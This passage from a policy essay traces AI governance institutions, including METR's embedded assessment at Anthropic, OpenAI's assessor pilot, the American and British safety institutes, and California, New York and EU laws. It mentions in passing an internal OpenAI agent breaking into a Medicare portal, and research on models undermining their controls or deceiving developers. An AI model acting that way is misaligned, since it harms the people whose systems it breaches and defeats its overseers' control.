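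The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied in 2020 that critics risked "ethics bashing", meaning dismissing moral argument because companies had misused it. Others defend soft promises on more practical grounds, saying they give employees, journalists and campaigners a standard to invoke. Some evidence for this comes from a study by Kogen, cited by Wang and colleagues, of an index that scores technology companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the scores gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information they could use.

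Nonbinding promises can also become law. The guidelines that disappointed Metzinger helped shape the European Union's AI Act, which bans social scoring, as he had wanted. But the Act doesn't apply to military systems, so it lacks the ban he wanted on autonomous weapons. In the United States, the FTC can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception. In 2011 Google settled the FTC's charges that it had broken its own privacy promises, and in 2012 it paid $22.5 million for violating that settlement. A specific promise about protecting users' data is much easier to enforce than a promise to "empower" a team.

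What happened at Google supports both the charge and the reply. In 2024, Google DeepMind employees could cite a written pledge that other employees had won six years earlier. But Google ignored them and then deleted the pledge. A soft standard helps most when the company can't easily withdraw it, or when outsiders know enough to notice that the company has broken it.

### Assessors inside Anthropic

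Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary testing would not be enough for ever, and that the public would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Two years later, some developers began to give METR and other outsiders much more access.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a group such as METR, which would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. In the promise, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026), he compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Both companies also signed a White House accord on superintelligence that month, which included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

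Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive this access. But METR's staff had been working at the company since 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. The arrangement therefore began before the public alarm of September, which hastened and probably widened it.

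METR's first assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic's employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

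In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with details of the private version that METR, not Anthropic, had made public. In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

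Readers have to take much of this on trust. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic could not veto what METR's six evaluators published, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that it could require them to remove certain sensitive findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. METR could tell readers this and list the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

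Anthropic said the redacted information was commercially confidential and could create a safety risk by helping other developers move faster. This explanation is plausible for a report about how to speed up AI research, but outsiders cannot judge whether it covers every deletion. A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions on 27 November. A week later, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

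### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers complained that the arrangement fell far short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards yet for such assessments and that the company expected to deepen the arrangement.

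The assessors have published the terms, which differ between groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to NPR, if an employee contacts the team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

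Apollo Research also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rules protect the company from gossip and misquotation, but they make it harder for an employee to warn the public through an assessor.

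*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the non-profit Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models and may read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which matters because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, but the public won't.

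Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will look inside OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's staff fix problems, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole because OpenAI had started it voluntarily. But he noted that OpenAI had presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

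### Do the assessors answer the charge?

Gyges thinks an arrangement like METR's can't restrain Anthropic and may even help it avoid real oversight. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. He wrote in September, before the terms came out, but they don't prevent Anthropic from ending METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government examiner whose findings it dislikes.

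Ajeya Cotra doubts that there is enough to audit yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. METR's experience partly supports her, since it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But Anthropic's claim about a factor of two was definite enough for METR to challenge, which suggests assessors can already be useful when a company commits to a number.

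The new arrangements are a clear improvement on the White House commitments and the election accord, under which companies mostly described their own work. Assessors have now seen internal records, and they may tell the public when a company has withheld something important from the final report. This makes pure ethics washing harder, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would take a risk by inviting people who can publish criticism. The arrangements also help outsiders, such as the researchers who spoke to NPR, who could criticise OpenAI because Altman had publicly promised employee-like access.

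The assessors still have no legal power to demand a document, and a company that ended the arrangement would suffer only some damage to its reputation. The arrangement has also yet to survive a change of leadership or a loss of public interest. Transluce's six-week assessment was due to begin in early December 2026. Transluce has said it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI has agreed that a broader assessment should follow in early 2027, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

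## Which public bodies and laws lasted

The government bodies and orders of 2023 have already been through a change of political leadership, unlike the new arrangements for assessors at AI companies. Britain elected a Labour government in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

### What remained of Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend or undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

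By then the agencies had done much of what the order required. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), which Biden's staff issued on the order's first anniversary, says that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due in the first year. This was the administration's account of its own work, and "completed" often meant that an agency had published a document or started a programme. For example, agencies had hired over 250 AI specialists, NIST had issued guidance on the risks of generative AI, and an AI safety board at the Department of Homeland Security had met three times.

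These efforts fared differently under Trump. In the week of the revocation, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the safety board. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI but kept agencies' chief AI officers and some of the safeguards. In May Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

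The reporting rules for AI developers, probably ChatGPT's main contribution to the order, did not last. According to the White House, companies had already filed reports with the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it never issued a final version, so the duty to report ended with the order.

The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, outlived the Biden order that called for it. Congress had already asked for a plan for the resource in a 2020 law. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 to make the pilot permanent, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

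### One American institute, three names

The American AI safety institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up separately, inside NIST. But its first director left in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) quoted campaigners who feared that layoffs would cripple it. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

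CAISI continued to test models. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month, the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

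The center has had little stability since then:

- In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.
- In June officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's latest order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
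- In July Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.
- In October a White House official said the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

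CAISI also got a third name that autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the phrase to diplomats' emails, speeches and job titles.

In November two former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

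Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026. Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan, for a total of about $15 million. ABC News says the British institute's budget is eight times the $10 million, and Transformer says it is almost six times the $15 million, which works out to roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and a larger budget for the center would not have changed who made the decisions. The center apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence, and the outcome depended more on people close to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary.

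The House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Like the summer's other AI bills, the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. A statute would make it harder for a president to close the center, but a president could still ignore its findings.

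### The British institute grows

The British institute kept its leading role under Labour. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By mid-2026 it employed more than three times as many people in total as its American counterpart.

On 14 February 2025 the institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the concerns that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, assigned to the institute: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not work on bias or free speech, although it had included bias and misinformation among the risks to study when it founded the institute in 2023. The change narrowed the institute's remit but left its tests for dangerous capabilities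 largely unchanged.

In 2025 the government allocated the institute £240 million in its multi-year spending plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, after the summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the institute already existed, ministers could respond to those incidents by giving it more money.

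Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and say that several other national institutes use its testing software. They count similar organisations in ten other countries. In their published accounts of the 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found.

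But the institute still depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Trump administration dropped the request 17 days later, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had no legal means of getting the models in the meantime.

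Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain has no such law. The government cannot demand access to a model, require a company to report an incident, or halt a release, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

### From safety to impact

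The summit series that began at Bletchley Park has also continued, though its aims have changed. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the original aim of safety. Ten countries and the EU agreed there to connect their safety institutes in an international network.

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the statement contained too little on national security and on how countries would govern AI in practice.

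India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 focused on economic development and wider access to AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed its declaration. Companies made voluntary commitments to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, whereas companies' earlier commitments in Seoul had concerned catastrophic risks. By the time of the India summit, the network of institutes had also dropped the word "safety" from its name.

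The most lasting product of the Bletchley summit is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments commissioned there. Yoshua Bengio leads it, and the second full edition came out just before the Indian summit. The report gives governments a common account of the risks but doesn't oblige them to act.

### From Seoul to Sacramento

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each company promised to say what level of severe risk from its models would be intolerable and how it would keep the risk below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies were to publish safety frameworks covering these points before the French summit.

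Some companies had begun publishing safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. A month later, the British government was encouraging companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all among the twenty Seoul signatories. The summit probably helped spread the practice, although some signatories never kept their promise.

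California legislators were working on the same idea before the Seoul summit. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required a written safety plan for the largest models. The version that passed in August also required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly serious harm, and allowed the attorney general to sue them.

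Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend an alternative.

The veto influenced the bill that followed it. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster, but did not require safety frameworks. The experts recommended more transparency in their final report in June, and Wiener added a requirement for safety frameworks in July. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after his veto.

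In the law's opening findings, legislators endorse the experts' principles. They also note that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some don't report enough to protect the public. The findings don't mention Seoul. The companies' promises therefore helped mainly by making the practice common, which let legislators present the law as a minimum standard for everyone. Anthropic endorsed the bill on similar grounds.

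SB 53 also keeps a threshold from Biden's revoked order, in the same wording. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Newsom had therefore accepted a size threshold after all, though with much lighter duties attached.

Since January 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish a safety framework for such models and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

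SB 53 leaves out the strongest promise from Seoul, that a company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within its limits. A company must follow its framework, but it largely decides what goes in the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping, in February 2026, a promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place.

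The law does let outsiders accuse a company that ignores its own framework of acting illegally, whereas under the Seoul commitments they could accuse it only of breaking a promise. The same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

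Under the reporting rule, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but the breach of the Medicare portal would probably not have qualified.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the text close to that of California's law. A new state office will oversee companies, which will have to report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027.

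### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, published a code of practice explaining the EU's duties for these models in July 2025, about ten weeks late. That month the Commission refused requests from European companies to suspend the timetable, and the duties took effect on 2 August. Companies whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

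The code requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, so what companies had promised to do in Seoul became part of European regulation too. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

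In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone other parts of the AI Act because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, would move from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products would move to August 2028. As a result, the duties that legislators strengthened after ChatGPT's launch are in force ahead of the high-risk rules the Commission proposed in 2021.

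### Survivors and casualties

| Body or law | Staff or legal force | Outside checks | Cost of breaking or ignoring it | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Legal force until January 2025 | Official progress reports | Federal enforcement, while it lasted | Revoked, though some programmes continue |
| American institute | Small staff, no power over companies | Few since it stopped publishing reports | None | Survived a new president with less influence |
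| British institute | Larger staff, no power over companies | Published research and parliamentary inquiries | None | Grew under a new government |
| Summits | Neither | Public declarations | None | Continue with different aims |
| Seoul commitments | Neither | Published frameworks | Damage to reputation | Some companies never complied |
| California's SB 53 | Legal force | Published frameworks and reports | Up to $1 million per violation | In force, but a new governor arrives in January 2027 |
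| New York's RAISE Act | Legal force from January 2027 | Published frameworks and a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in effect |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Legal force and the AI Office's staff | Summaries of training data and official supervision | Up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million | In force despite pressure for delay |

The three laws, all passed by legislatures, come closest to durable commitments. Biden's order also had legal force, but another president could revoke it with a signature. Computer security followed a similar course in the 1980s, when Congress took over part of a policy that Reagan had set in NSDD-145.

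Money and political support matter as well as legal force. The British and American institutes began within days of each other with much the same powers, but the British one has grown while the American one has lost influence. The British institute had more money from the start and kept the support of both governing parties. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI and can pass on its findings directly.

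### Was the policy window too small?

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that AI safety advocates had attempted too much regulation with the opportunity that ChatGPT created. He was writing in December 2024, after the veto of SB 1047 and Trump's election victory. He thought that founding safety institutes had been the best use of that opportunity, and that advocates should have concentrated on funding them and protecting them in law.

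He first argues that the window opened before AI models could do most of the things advocates feared. To win support for strict rules, advocates had to describe future dangers vividly, which led officials to expect those dangers soon. When early evidence suggested that models gave little help with biological weapons, the advocates lost credibility. The rules also imposed immediate paperwork on companies, while any benefit was years away and nobody would notice a disaster that had not happened.

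Leicht also thought the campaigns had made lasting enemies. Safety advocates in Europe wanted rules for general-purpose models, but they ended up defending the entire AI Act alongside groups with other aims. In California, academics and small companies united against SB 1047, and he expected them to organise faster next time. Institutes had provoked much less opposition. Their staff could build expertise and trust, so that officials would listen to them when the dangers became more concrete and another opportunity to make policy arose.

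He had described Biden's order as in peril, and Trump revoked it less than seven weeks later. He also expected organised opposition, and in August 2025 technology investors launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI rules. He expected moderate harms to raise awareness before any catastrophe, as the breaches of 2026 did.

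However, his argument depended on the dangers remaining speculative for longer than they did. In May 2025, less than six months after his article, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. By October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, was publicly describing hostile groups' interest in using AI for that purpose. Advocates who had warned about biological risks in 2023 were perhaps two years early, a short time compared with how long governments take to write a law.

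SB 53 also weakens Leicht's claim that SB 1047 was a failure that left behind only a stronger opposition. The veto of SB 1047 led to the experts' report, and the report led to a law within a year. In Kingdon's terms, the failed bill helped to keep a proposal ready. Leicht could fairly reply that SB 53 is far from the comprehensive regulation that the advocates wanted, and that it passed partly because Wiener had given up the most contested requirements.

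The American institute's history gives mixed support to Leicht's advice. He blamed its political troubles on its connection to Biden's order, but it outlasted the order and then lost influence for other reasons, including the administration's hostility to Anthropic and rivalry over who should review models. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, Washington had the kind of opportunity he had wanted institutes to prepare for. According to the television station KQ2, the administration had no oversight system to fall back on and used an export-control order instead. But Congress had never put the institute into law or given it much money, so nobody in the United States has tried the strategy Leicht recommended.

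Britain has come closer to trying it. Its institute has money, skilled staff and several years of credibility. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee relied on that reputation in calling for a law to back the institute's work. A few weeks later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he feared that Britain might lose access to models developed abroad if it acted alone.
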